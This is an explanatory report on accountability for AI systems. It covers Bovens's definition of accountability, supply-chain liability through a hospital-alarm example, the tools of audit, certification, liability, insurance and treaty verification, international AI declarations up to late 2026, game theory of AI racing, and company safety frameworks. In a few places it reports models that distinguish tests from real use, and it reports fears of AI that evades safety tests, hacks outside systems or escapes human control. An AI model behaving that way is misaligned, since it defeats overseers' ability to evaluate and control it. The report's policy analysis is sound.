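# Accountability for human-AI systems in the absence of global agreement

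## What accountability means and which tools can provide it

Accountability for artificial intelligence (AI) concerns who must answer for the effects of AI systems, to whom, and what happens if the answer is unsatisfactory. A small number of companies in a few countries train the most capable models. Organisations nearly everywhere build those models into products, and a person harmed by a bad output may live under a different government from everyone who helped produce it. No single set of binding rules covers all of these places. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that most efforts to manage the risks of general-purpose AI remained voluntary, although a few jurisdictions had begun to write some of them into law.

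Much of this AI works as part of a human-AI system, in which software produces a score, a draft or an action and a person approves it, overrides it or simply relies on it. Examples include a loan officer using a credit model and a nurse using an alarm that predicts which patients will get worse. Proposals for holding someone accountable for such systems range from company promises to a treaty between states. Comparing them requires a fairly strict definition of accountability, because people use the word for almost any good conduct in public life.

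### A relation with four parts

The standard strict definition of accountability comes from *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), by the public administration scholar Mark Bovens. He describes a relationship in which one party, the actor, must give another, the forum, reasons for what it has done. The forum can question the actor and judge its answers, and the actor may suffer consequences. Bovens had the institutions of the European Union in mind, but the definition also fits companies, and writers on AI have largely adopted it. It gives accountability four parts: someone who must answer, someone they answer to, an account based on evidence, and consequences.

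A person or an organisation must answer for an AI system, because a model has no money or career to lose. *Can AI be Accountable?* (Kun, 2025) sometimes treats the AI itself as the agent under scrutiny, but in practice the questions go to a "responsible party" such as the company that built it.

The forum can be a court, a regulator, a parliament, a professional body or an organised group of customers. Forums ask for different information and apply different standards, so an organisation can satisfy one and fail another. After a death in hospital, a court will ask whether anyone broke the law, while a medical tribunal will ask whether a particular doctor met the profession's standards.

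Bovens requires that the forum be able to challenge the information it receives, so the account has to rest on evidence the forum can test. This is hard with AI because, as Kun points out, the forum can often learn the details only if the party under scrutiny cooperates.

Scholars disagree about whether accountability requires consequences. Some think that reporting and debate are enough. Bovens sided with those who also require the possibility of sanctions, though not their actual use, and he counted informal sanctions such as a ruined reputation. The forum does not have to impose sanctions itself. An ombudsman, for example, can expose a failure and leave parliament to put pressure on the minister. Kun holds that there is no accountability without a sanction. Bovens's wider reading seems more useful for AI, since a damning public report can drive customers away from a company even if no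 regulator ever acts on it.

Bovens also held that accountability concerns past conduct, and classed orders and financial incentives given in advance as forms of control. Some checks on an AI product before it goes on sale can still count as accountability under this definition. A developer that explains its training and testing to an inspector a week before release is accounting for what it has already done, even though no harm has occurred.

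### Transparency, responsibility and trust

A company that publishes a long safety report has been transparent, but it is accountable only if someone in particular can question the report and act on a bad answer. *LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), a review of 122 studies of accountability for language models, calls transparency on its own "publication without consequence".

*Establishing and Evaluating Trustworthy AI* (2024) defines responsibility as obligations set in advance, and accountability as the obligation to report one's conduct to an authority and justify it. A developer may sincerely accept responsibility for testing its models, even in writing, but it isn't accountable if nobody outside the company has the power to ask whether it did.

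Trust is different again, because it is placed by the people on the other side of the relationship. The philosopher Onora O'Neill, in the lecture *What makes a Good Auditor?*, argued that trust is valuable to those who place it only if they place it well. Professional investors trusted the fraudster Bernard Madoff with billions, while some parents distrusted a measles vaccine that was safer than the disease. Both groups lacked a way to tell which claims deserved trust, and a higher or lower general level of trust would not have helped. For O'Neill, a good system of accountability gives people a reason to behave in a trustworthy way and gives everyone else evidence for judging whether they have.

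Many accountability systems fail at one or both of these jobs. O'Neill cites school league tables that count a pass in any subject equally, and notes that polls generally showed trust falling during the decades when accountability grew stricter. The polls don't prove that accountability caused the fall, and O'Neill allows that some of the distrust was earned. But they suggest that public reassurance is a poor measure of an AI policy. A better test is whether a hospital manager who isn't an engineer could use the results to tell a careful developer from a careless one.

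### The chain behind one hospital alarm

That manager is near the end of a long supply chain. Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, used public documents to chart the links between about 9,700 organisations in the industry, from chip makers and cloud companies to model developers and the businesses that use their products. These links form a network more than a line. ByteDance, for instance, has obtained OpenAI's models through a licence from Microsoft. The map is skewed towards the large model companies from which the search began, and it leaves out private deals, so the real network is larger.

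Two terms matter for following a single product through it. The developer is the organisation that builds the model, and the deployer is the organisation that puts it to use. (Usage varies: the EU's AI Act, its main law on the subject, has "provider" for the organisation that puts a system on the market under its own name, and some scholars call the firms in the middle deployers.)

Hospitals now commonly use software that reads vital signs and warns nurses when a patient is getting worse. One such tool, Robot Laura, had processed more than 8.6 million patient visits in Brazil by 2021, according to *Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026). Suppose a hospital uses similar software, with a model that a company trained in a second country and that runs on rented servers in a third. One night the software gives no warning, the nurse does not call a doctor, and the patient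 dies. Who could demand an account, and from whom?

The chip supplier answers to its customers under contract and to its own government, which can restrict its exports. The patient's family has no way to hold it accountable and, unless a chip failed, no grievance against it. Chip makers matter to accountability mainly because everyone further down the supply chain depends on them, so they are a convenient place for a government to apply pressure.

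The company that runs the servers answers to whoever rents them and to the authorities of the country where they are located. If the records of that night are stored on those servers, a health inspector from the hospital's country may need foreign help to get them. *Becoming Suspicious Across Borders* (2026) describes a similar difficulty in financial surveillance, where legal standards change as data cross borders.

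The developer knows most about how the model tends to fail. Regulators in its home country can question it if their law gives them the power. The hospital can ask for whatever its contract allows. The family could sue in its own courts, but a judgment is worth little unless the developer has assets there or a foreign court will enforce it.

The hospital, as deployer, is the easiest to reach because it answers to a health ministry, local courts and patients, but it may have the least to tell them. According to *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026), an organisation in this position can be unaware of a risk because companies further up the supply chain kept it confidential, because they never noticed it themselves, or because it arose only once their separate technologies were working together. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) adds that software providers have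 in some settings shifted risk management to their users, who lack the practical control to do it.

The nurse answers to the hospital and to a professional body. Philosophers use the term "responsibility gap" for the problem of whether it is fair to blame someone for relying on an alarm that did not sound. That problem needs a separate discussion.

The patient has the best claim to an account and doesn't owe one to anyone. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) says that being harmed through someone's blameworthy action almost always qualifies a person to demand an explanation. Here the family has the strongest claim of anyone in the chain but is the least able to press it.

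Bovens called the difficulty of assigning responsibility when many people contribute to an outcome "the problem of many hands". Within one organisation, a workable answer is to hold the whole organisation liable and let it assign blame internally. This is no longer enough when the contributors belong to several organisations under several governments. Galdon Clavell and Magaard observe that each organisation can then truthfully say that the obligation belongs to someone else, and that a country with a small share of the developer's market may have nobody it can effectively hold to account. Reed and colleagues would still assign responsibility in such cases, keeping the organisation using the AI as the main accountable party and adding duties for the others in proportion to what each knew, controlled and could have prevented.

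### Five tools

In an audit, an outside party uses non-public information to check a developer's claims, systems and practices. Companies also audit themselves, but *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) reports that outsiders do not regard internal audits as credible, partly because companies rarely share the results. Auditors can work before release or while a product is in use. The depth of audits varies widely, and a proposed scale of AI Assurance Levels would grade it. The weak point is what happens after an audit. Galdon Clavell and Magaard, whose organisation Eticas carries out audits and so has an interest, describe an audit of a Latin American system that scored 3.9 million children for welfare risk. The audit found that the model in practice detected poverty. The auditors delivered their report in March 2020, but it has never been published.

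Certification is a formal statement by a recognised body that a product, process or organisation meets a stated standard. The applicant normally pays, and another body may accredit the certifier, which means officially recognising it as competent. Where the law makes a certificate compulsory, a product that is refused one cannot be sold. The EU's AI Act requires an assessment of this kind for high-risk systems, in certain cases by an independent "notified body", though the law will not take full effect until 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline (updated in October 2026). Buyers have to check carefully what a certificate covers. The international standard ISO/IEC 42001 covers how an organisation manages AI, so a developer could hold that certificate and still sell the hospital a bad alarm.

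Courts impose liability after someone has been harmed, but the prospect of a lawsuit can make a company careful well before then. Under negligence, a defendant pays only if it failed to take reasonable care, whereas under strict liability it pays regardless of how careful it was. The difference is large for AI because negligence depends on which risks the defendant could have foreseen, and some AI failures surprise even the systems' makers. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive extends strict liability to the makers of defective software and components, as *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes. The law can be less settled elsewhere. *AI and Consumer Rights in India* (2026) examines whether the company behind a diagnostic algorithm should be liable, and finds that existing product law may not fit the way AI companies divide the work.

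Insurance moves the cost of liability to an insurer in return for a premium. The insurer has its own money at stake, so it has reason to examine a developer or a hospital before offering cover, and it can charge more, exclude certain risks or refuse. These measures only hurt organizations that need cover because of a law, a contract or their own caution. Insurance can also give the party at fault less reason to change after a lawsuit, since it no longer pays the full cost.

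Treaty verification is how states check that other states keep an agreement, for example through declarations, inspections and remote monitoring. The actor is a government, and the forum is the other members or an inspectorate that they fund. Nuclear inspection is the familiar model. For the most capable AI systems, treaty verification is still a proposal. It would do little for the family in the hospital case, since its purpose is to stop states from building or using dangerous systems in breach of their promises.

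| Tool | What it checks | When it acts | Who usually pays | Sanction behind it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit | A developer's claims, systems and practices | Before release or during use | The audited company, a customer or an outside funder | None of its own; bad publicity, lost business or action by a regulator |
| Certification | Whether a product, process or organisation meets a stated standard | Mostly before harm, with renewals | The applicant | Refusal or withdrawal; loss of the market where the law requires a certificate |
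| Liability | Whether a defendant must pay for a particular harm | After harm, though the threat works earlier | The claimant to bring the case; the defendant if it loses | Compensation ordered by a court |
| Insurance | How likely and how costly claims against a customer are | Before cover starts, and again after a claim | The insured company, through premiums | Dearer cover, narrower cover or none |
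| Treaty verification | Whether a state is keeping an agreement | Continuously, ideally before harm | The member states | Diplomatic pressure, countermeasures, collapse of the agreement |

The table has no row for company commitments because they are promises, which an auditor, a court or an insurer can then hold the company to. The five tools also depend on one another. An audit produces evidence but cannot impose a penalty. That can come from a court, which may see the evidence only years later, and only if the claimant can afford to look for it.

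### Three questions that divide the proposals

Outsiders may struggle to check a developer. Every tool in the table needs someone who can see enough and is free to report it. Bengio and colleagues found that testing before release had become harder because models more often distinguish a test from real use. Even well-funded organisations can fail to get access. Galdon Clavell and Magaard report that Amnesty International tried to audit a public system in the Indian state of Telangana but could not get access to it.

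When people and AI share a decision, many rules assume that a person makes the final choice. Reed and colleagues warn that this person may end up approving whatever the software suggests. Some systems now act without any approval. Proposals differ over whether accountability should then stay with the person, move to the organisation that chose the software, or move to the developer.

The EU's AI Act binds foreign companies that want to sell in the EU, even if their own countries have not adopted similar rules. A developer might respond by applying the European standard everywhere, selling a different version elsewhere, or staying out of the EU market. The hospital's protection depends on which of these the developer chooses.

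## What governments have agreed about AI and where they disagree

Governments are far from sharing a set of binding rules, so the hospital's protection depends on where a foreign developer chooses to sell. Since 2023 they have mostly produced declarations of intent, which no court can enforce. A government that ignores one risks embarrassment at most. In Bovens's terms, the signatories have made a promise without naming a forum that can question them about it. The main exception is a treaty from the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU.

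### Declarations, one treaty and two UN bodies

| Text | Who joined | Notable absences | Does it bind? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries, including the US and China, and the EU | Russia | No |
| Seoul Declaration, May 2024 | Ten countries, including the US, and the EU | China | No |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | 27 countries, including the US, and the EU | China | No |
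| Council of Europe convention on AI, open since September 2024 | The US, the UK, the EU and others have signed | China | Yes, for states that ratify it |
| Paris summit statement, February 2025 | About 60 countries, including China and India | The US and the UK | No |
| UN resolution on a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue, August 2025 | The General Assembly, by consensus | None | It creates two advisory bodies and puts no limits on AI |

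The British government held the first of these summits at Bletchley Park. Computer Weekly reported that the signatories listed everyday concerns such as fairness, bias and privacy alongside "substantial risks" from deliberate misuse and from losing control of a system. Such a broad list probably made it easier for 28 governments to sign, but it also left them free to work on whichever items they preferred.

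In Seoul, ministers went further and agreed to work out thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be severe unless its developer reduced them. China took part in the summit but did not sign the agreement.

The US and the UK both refused to sign the Paris summit's statement, for nearly opposite reasons. US Vice President J. D. Vance told the summit that nobody would win the future of AI by hand-wringing about safety. The British government complained that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not address national security seriously enough. At the next summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, both countries joined China and more than 80 other governments in a declaration built around voluntary initiatives. This suggests that the US and China can agree on a text, at least when it commits them to little.

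The Council of Europe's convention goes further by requiring parties to make sure that public authorities' use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and to offer remedies when it violates people's rights. But the convention exempts national security, and it lets each party decide whether to apply the same obligations to private companies or to deal with them by "other appropriate measures". It does not bind signatories until they ratify it, and it needed five ratifications, including at least three from Council members, to enter into force. The convention might give the family in the hospital case some help if the hospital is public, but it would give them little against a private developer in a country that had not ratified it.

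The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI consists of 40 experts who summarise the evidence on risks and benefits without prescribing policy. Governments and others discuss that evidence at the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Neither body covers military AI. Chatham House, a London think tank, argues that the UN generally can't override the will of states on technology, and that deciding by consensus tends to weaken its texts. That's a fair criticism of the UN as a regulator, but it applies less to the panel, whose job is to give governments a common set of facts to argue from.

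### The autumn of 2026

On 21 September 2026, President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway published a joint appeal about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems. Støre had explained the reasoning a few days earlier, after a public warning from a researcher at the AI developer Anthropic. In Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026), he said governments would have stepped in if three leaders of arms companies had said they were losing control of what they made.

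*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which is on the website of the President of the Republic of Finland, makes three demands. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluators who get enough access to assess the risks. Governments should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and ensure that every region has access to expertise and trusted evaluation. UN members should "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross certain capability thresholds.

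The leaders call for mandatory testing but don't say who would require it, and a state could explore creating an institution without ever creating it. Still, the third demand goes well beyond anything in the Bletchley text. It describes something like a forum in Bovens's sense, which could at least ask a government or a company what it was doing.

Leaders from 20 countries signed the Call at its launch, including Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates, as did the president of the European Commission. The US and China did not sign, and the UK, France, Japan and India had not signed at that point. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported 21 countries a day later, and *Nórsko žiada EÚ, aby sa sústredila na konkrétne výsledky v oblasti AI* (Teraz.sk, 2026) reported about 30 by 2 November. The Call is not binding.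 Few of the signatory countries have a frontier developer on their own territory, so to carry out the first demand, most would need the cooperation of an American or Chinese company, or the EU's power over its market.

France, Japan and the UK did join a second text seven weeks later. The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments and nine companies as signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, which added pledges of their own. The US and China again did not sign. The declaration is unusual in coming close to addressing cross-border accountability. In it, policy makers "recognize the need" for legal frameworks to clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage, including where the harm crosses borders. That wording would presumably not cover a single death in a hospital. The promise that is easiest to check is to publish the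 non-sensitive results of model evaluations in a standard format and to build a public repository for them. The signatories were more cautious about sharing incident reports, and agreed only to explore whether a new mechanism would help.

After a summit in Washington in September, the two largest AI powers, the United States and China, announced a channel for handling AI-related incidents and faster work on military crisis communications, CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Analysts quoted in the article saw no major breakthrough but thought the new working groups could stop disputes from escalating.

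Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said on television that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes two versions of the commitment. The first covers "any military decisions". Under the second, neither side should launch a "major military operation" without a human involved. A drone that picks its own targets during an operation ordered by a general would satisfy the second version but might well break the first.

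China's account of the meeting does not mention military use. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says that the two countries should communicate and coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control, but the passage does not say that Trump agreed. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) describes an agreement on guardrails without listing any of them. Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the understanding would work. For now, the understanding is best treated as an oral one that one party has described in public. Xi and President Joe Biden set a narrower precedent in November 2024, when they affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

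Britain wants a text that both powers would sign. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon reach a tipping point at which it improves itself without human direction. According to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The G20 is a sensible place to try, since its members include the US, China, India, the EU and the African Union. But it works by consensus, so any one of them could block or weaken the compact. Britain has no draft text to show yet. *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, 2026) reports that Burnham has indicated that international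 principles should come before a dedicated British AI law. If every government took that view, all of them would delay their own AI laws until they reached an international agreement.

### Four kinds of disagreement

Governments disagree about which risks matter. The leaders who signed the Call were worried about capable systems that evade safety tests and break into real-world computers. The Council of Europe started from concerns about discrimination and the abuse of state power. In Paris, Vance treated excessive regulation as a danger in its own right, and in November Bessent worried mainly about "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. These fears are compatible, but addressing them requires different agreements. A state that mainly fears its rival's models will want to stay ahead and may see a shared limit as a handicap. Chatham House adds that companies own most of the technical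 evidence, which makes it hard for governments to agree on an assessment of the risks even when they try.

Governments also disagree about who should regulate AI. The US government's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) describes a race for global dominance in AI and criticises international bodies for promoting burdensome rules, although it also calls for American agencies to test frontier models for national security risks. At the UN in September 2025, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, rejected centralised international control of AI outright. China's *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) supports discussion within the UN framework, and in 2025 China proposed a new world organisation for cooperation on AI. The EU has chosen to legislate for itself and then look for partners. The European Commission signed the Call, though Chatham House sees a general shift in EU policy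 from safety towards competitiveness.

Chatham House explains the American position by saying that the US has no incentive to constrain its industry through international agreements when it can regulate at home. This explanation seems incomplete, because American law cannot stop a Chinese laboratory from making a dangerous mistake, and only some form of agreement or pressure could.

Two governments could agree on the risks and the right rules and still not trust each other to keep their word. According to Chatham House, China cannot accept verification that gives third parties access to training processes or to confidential model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. The US shows its distrust through export controls. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent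 in data centres abroad. Bessent insisted that the military understanding had "nothing to do with competition", but in the same interview he called the American lead the best defence against Chinese models. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) quotes a consultant who expected progress on farm trade first because it was much easier than AI or chips, and who thought it might build some trust.

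Governments also disagree about who should gain from AI. China has raised this issue repeatedly since Bletchley, where its vice minister of technology, Wu Zhaohui, said that every country had a right to use AI whatever its size or strength, as Courthouse News reported. That position suits a government whose companies face American chip controls, and it is close to what many developing countries want. The African Union's *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024) is mainly about using AI for development, which requires data, computing infrastructure and skills. Chatham House finds that many poorer countries put access to these things ahead of writing their own rules. It also finds that worry about access to frontier technology has reduced the appetite for strict governance among middle powers, states with less weight than the US or China but more than most. Apparently in response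 to such concerns, the Call promises to strengthen oversight without widening the gap between countries. Kenya and South Africa signed it at the launch.

### Why states that fear the same accident may still race

Even if every government accepted that a badly tested frontier model could cause a disaster, they might not reach an agreement. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, gives two reasons why.

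Suppose two states, A and B, can each develop AI carefully or fast. The illustrative numbers below show how good each outcome is for each state, with A's number first. The first game is a prisoner's dilemma.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B is careful | B is fast |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A is fast | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B is careful, A gets 3 by being careful and 4 by being fast. If B is fast, A gets 0 by being careful and 1 by being fast. A does better by being fast in both cases, and the same is true for B. So both choose to be fast and get 1 each, when they could have gotten 3 each if both had been careful.

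The payoffs can already include the fear of an accident. For example, being alone in front might be worth 6 to a state if nothing could go wrong, but only 4 given the risk of disaster. The state is afraid, but the advantage still outweighs the fear.

If an accident would hurt the fast state more, or if its leaders think one is more likely, then racing ahead alone is worth only 2 and the states are in an assurance game.

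| Assurance game | B is careful | B is fast |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| A is fast | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

A's best choice now depends on B's. A does better by being careful if B is careful (3 rather than 2), and by being fast if B is fast (1 rather than 0). It is stable for both to be careful or for both to be fast, because a state that changed course alone would do worse. Two governments could end up both being fast, the worse of the two outcomes, purely because neither trusts the other.

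A's better choice depends on the probability *p* that A assigns to B being careful. A's average payoff is 3*p* from care and 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or *p* + 1, from speed. Care is better when 3*p* is greater than *p* + 1, so *p* must be above one half. A needs more confidence in B if falling behind is worse. For example, if the payoff for a state that is careful alone drops from 0 to −3, A must be more than 80% confident that B will be careful.

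Verification and reassurance can solve the assurance game. An inspector who shows A that B is being careful raises *p*, and a hotline, a shared incident report or a history of kept promises might do the same. Once *p* is high enough, A chooses care out of self-interest, without anyone having to threaten a penalty.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the same inspector achieves nothing alone. Speed is worth 4*p* + (1 − *p*) = 3*p* + 1, which is always 1 more than care, so A gains by racing even if A is certain that B is careful. The states would have to change the payoffs. A reliable penalty of more than 1 for racing ahead alone would reduce that payoff from 4 to below 3 and turn the game into an assurance game. Verification would then matter a great deal, because nobody can punish a breach they can't detect.

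Repeated play can supply the penalty. Suppose the two states play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, and each stays careful until the other races, then races in every later round. A state that races first gains 1 in that round and loses 2 in each later one. It does at least as well by staying careful if it values each round at least one third as much as the round before. But this works only if there are later rounds. Chatham House describes the prize in the US-Chinese competition as a superintelligence that would give the winner an advantage no rival could match. A government that believes this may expect no later rounds after the first.

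The two states may also have different payoffs. If A has the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma and B those of the assurance game, A will race whatever B does, and B will race too if it even suspects this. A real government's payoffs are harder to determine than those in either table, because ministries disagree with one another and companies have their own aims.

The tables help to explain why the US and China have found some things easier to talk about than others. Neither would gain much from an AI that started a major military operation by mistake, so human control over such decisions looks like an assurance game, for which a crisis channel is a reasonable tool. The race for the most capable models looks more like a prisoner's dilemma, at least to officials who consider a lead the best defence. A serious accident could change that by persuading both governments that being alone in front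 is worth less than the payoff of 3 used here. Chatham House expects that lasting international governance may come only after a crisis.

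## The case for company commitments

A company can promise to test its models without waiting for a disaster or for the United States and China to trust each other. Supporters see this as the main advantage of company commitments. They add that developers know their own systems best, can act in weeks, and can apply the same safeguard in every country where they have customers.

A developer has the model's weights, the training records and the engineers who built it, while an outsider starts with none of these. President Trump made this point after a lunch with AI executives in September 2026, saying it was "very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models" (quoted in Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The accord the executives signed that day rests on a similar belief, that "every company is responsible for developing its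 own technology safely" (quoted in Free Press Journal, *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*, 2026).

The accord also shows how quickly companies can move. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, came up with the idea around a state dinner for Xi Jinping and sent round a draft, and five other companies signed the following week, according to Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, is still not fully in effect five years after the European Commission proposed it. A company acting alone can be faster still. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model with an apparent ability to find weaknesses in the world's software, and Newsday (2026) reported that the company had given access only to a small group of trusted partners. OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety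 concerns the day before the White House lunch.

A safeguard that a developer builds into a model can also reach users everywhere at once. The hospital in the earlier example could benefit from one even if its country had no AI law.

The American government prefers this approach. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Zuckerberg called the accord a start "that the whole industry could come to". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed it but said that how to address AI's "very real risks" was still under discussion.

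Developers' knowledge of their systems is a good reason for them to run tests, but a weaker reason to let them judge the results alone. Duball cites a New York Times report that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about cybersecurity months before the hack of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. OpenAI now faces a lawsuit over the hack. If the report is right, people inside the company knew enough to worry, and nobody outside was in a position to ask about their concerns.

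### How a safety framework works

The most detailed commitments are in safety frameworks, which are developers' written rules for finding, measuring and reducing severe risks from their models. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is fairly typical. It covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that can improve itself.

For each of these risks, the company sets capability thresholds, which describe the abilities that would make a model dangerous. For biological and chemical risks, a model reaches the "High" threshold if it can give a novice meaningful help in making a known threat, and the "Critical" threshold if it can help an expert create a highly dangerous new one.

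Staff then test the model, starting with automated tests that they can repeat often and following up with slower work such as trials with human experts. A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release, such as filters that block dangerous requests and security against theft of the weights. A model that reaches Critical also needs safeguards during development.

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. The company's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the process.

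The evidence is often unclear, so a company may have to act before it knows whether a model has crossed a threshold. In May 2025, Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help someone with basic technical training make a weapon of mass destruction.

Such a framework gives engineers a rule they can point to when a manager wants to release a model early. It also gives outsiders a specific standard for judging the company's conduct. But the company writes the thresholds, runs the tests, makes the decision and can amend the rules, so it is both the actor and most of the forum in Bovens's sense. Frameworks are also narrow, since a warning system that misses one dying patient would fall far below all of these thresholds.

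### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed a one-page text called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, also called the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's Jeff Bezos attended the accompanying lunch, but neither company signed. All the signatories are American, so the accord does not cover Chinese developers.

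It contains four commitments and originally had no dates. The White House published the first deadlines on 3 December, after its AI task force met the six companies. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists these deadlines.

| Commitment | Deadline | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls to monitor models' capabilities and alignment, and to stop them hacking other systems | Publish a roadmap and timeline by 31 December 2026; have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027 | How strict the standards must be |
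| An internal team to check that the controls work and fix problems | Form the team by 31 December 2026 | What happens if managers overrule the team |
| Assessments by an independent external auditor or evaluator | Hire an auditor by 31 December 2026 | Who qualifies, and when the audit must finish |
| An independent board committee to receive the reports and oversee the response | Aim to hold a compliance review by 31 January 2027 | Whether anyone outside the company will see the reports |

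A company could hire an auditor on 31 December, receive the first report in 2028 and still have met every deadline in the table. It could also choose an undemanding auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord does not define independence, so two companies could keep the same promise with very different levels of rigour. (Desai runs a firm that sells such assessments, and would gain from stricter rules.)

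Nobody has announced a penalty for missing a deadline. Trump described the accord as "morally binding". LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, calls the new deadlines binding but adds that the consequences of missing them are unknown. Stan calls the pledges "voluntary", which seems more accurate.

The task force may become a real forum. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it, and it has already told the companies to report incidents. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, quotes the warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". Officials who can summon six chief executives have some power over them even without a statute. But that power depends on the president staying interested, and Trump said on the day of the signing that the government would not support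 "guardrails".

### Secret tests and royal principles

The US government also tests some models itself. Under an executive order that Trump signed on 2 June 2026, developers can choose to let the government examine the national security risks of their most advanced systems for up to 30 days before release. Newsday reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed the order, and that the director of the National Security Agency would lead the selection of models to examine.

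This scheme addresses one weakness of a safety framework, because the people judging the model do not work for the company that wants to sell it. They may also know things about weapons and cyberattacks that no company does. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, supported the voluntary approach but called the agency director's discretion a "dangerous precedent". The government could use that discretion against a company it was fighting with, and at the time it was in a legal dispute with Anthropic.

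Outsiders cannot easily judge that danger because the government kept the terms of the testing confidential. On 9 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and 27 other organisations asked Trump to publish them. The signatories ranged from the conservative Americans for Prosperity to the progressive Public Citizen. They accepted that some details might have to stay secret, but wanted to know the standards, the requirements and how the process works. They also feared that a framework known only to the largest companies would disadvantage smaller and open-source developers.

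Their complaint is stronger for buyers and foreign governments than for the American officials who see the results. Secret tests can help the US government prepare for a dangerous model, but they can't help a hospital abroad choose between two suppliers, because the hospital doesn't know what the government tested or what counted as a pass.

The Dumfries House Principles, which companies signed in Britain in early December 2026, are public but much vaguer. King Charles III had invited developers and others to Dumfries House in Scotland two months earlier, and the Ditchley Foundation, a non-profit that works on British-American relations, drafted the text. The signatories include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft. The ten principles include human control, fairness, protection of the environment and models that are "safe, honest and transparent by design". LaCasse reports that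 it is unclear whether the principles bind anyone. It would be difficult to show that a company had broken a promise to respect human dignity, so a promise to hire an auditor by a certain date is worth more.

### Whether companies keep their promises

Companies have made enough promises since 2023 for researchers to check some of them. Seven companies signed the first White House commitments in July of that year. *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* (Ee and O'Brien) lists them as Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and Inflection. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple followed in 2024. The first of the eight commitments was to have people inside and outside the company attack its models to find dangerous behaviour, known as red-teaming.

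Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 companies against their commitments in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They turned each commitment into detailed criteria and searched for public evidence that companies had met them. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, while the average was a little over half. Companies did worst on protecting model weights from theft, averaging 17%, with 11 of the 16 scoring zero.

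These scores measure what companies disclosed. A company that had excellent security but never described it would score zero, and companies can have legitimate reasons to keep quiet about security. So the 17% does not prove that the weights were badly protected. It does mean that three years ago the public had almost no way to tell whether most signatories had kept that promise, and it still has almost none. Wang and colleagues recommend that future pledges come with disclosures that outsiders can verify.

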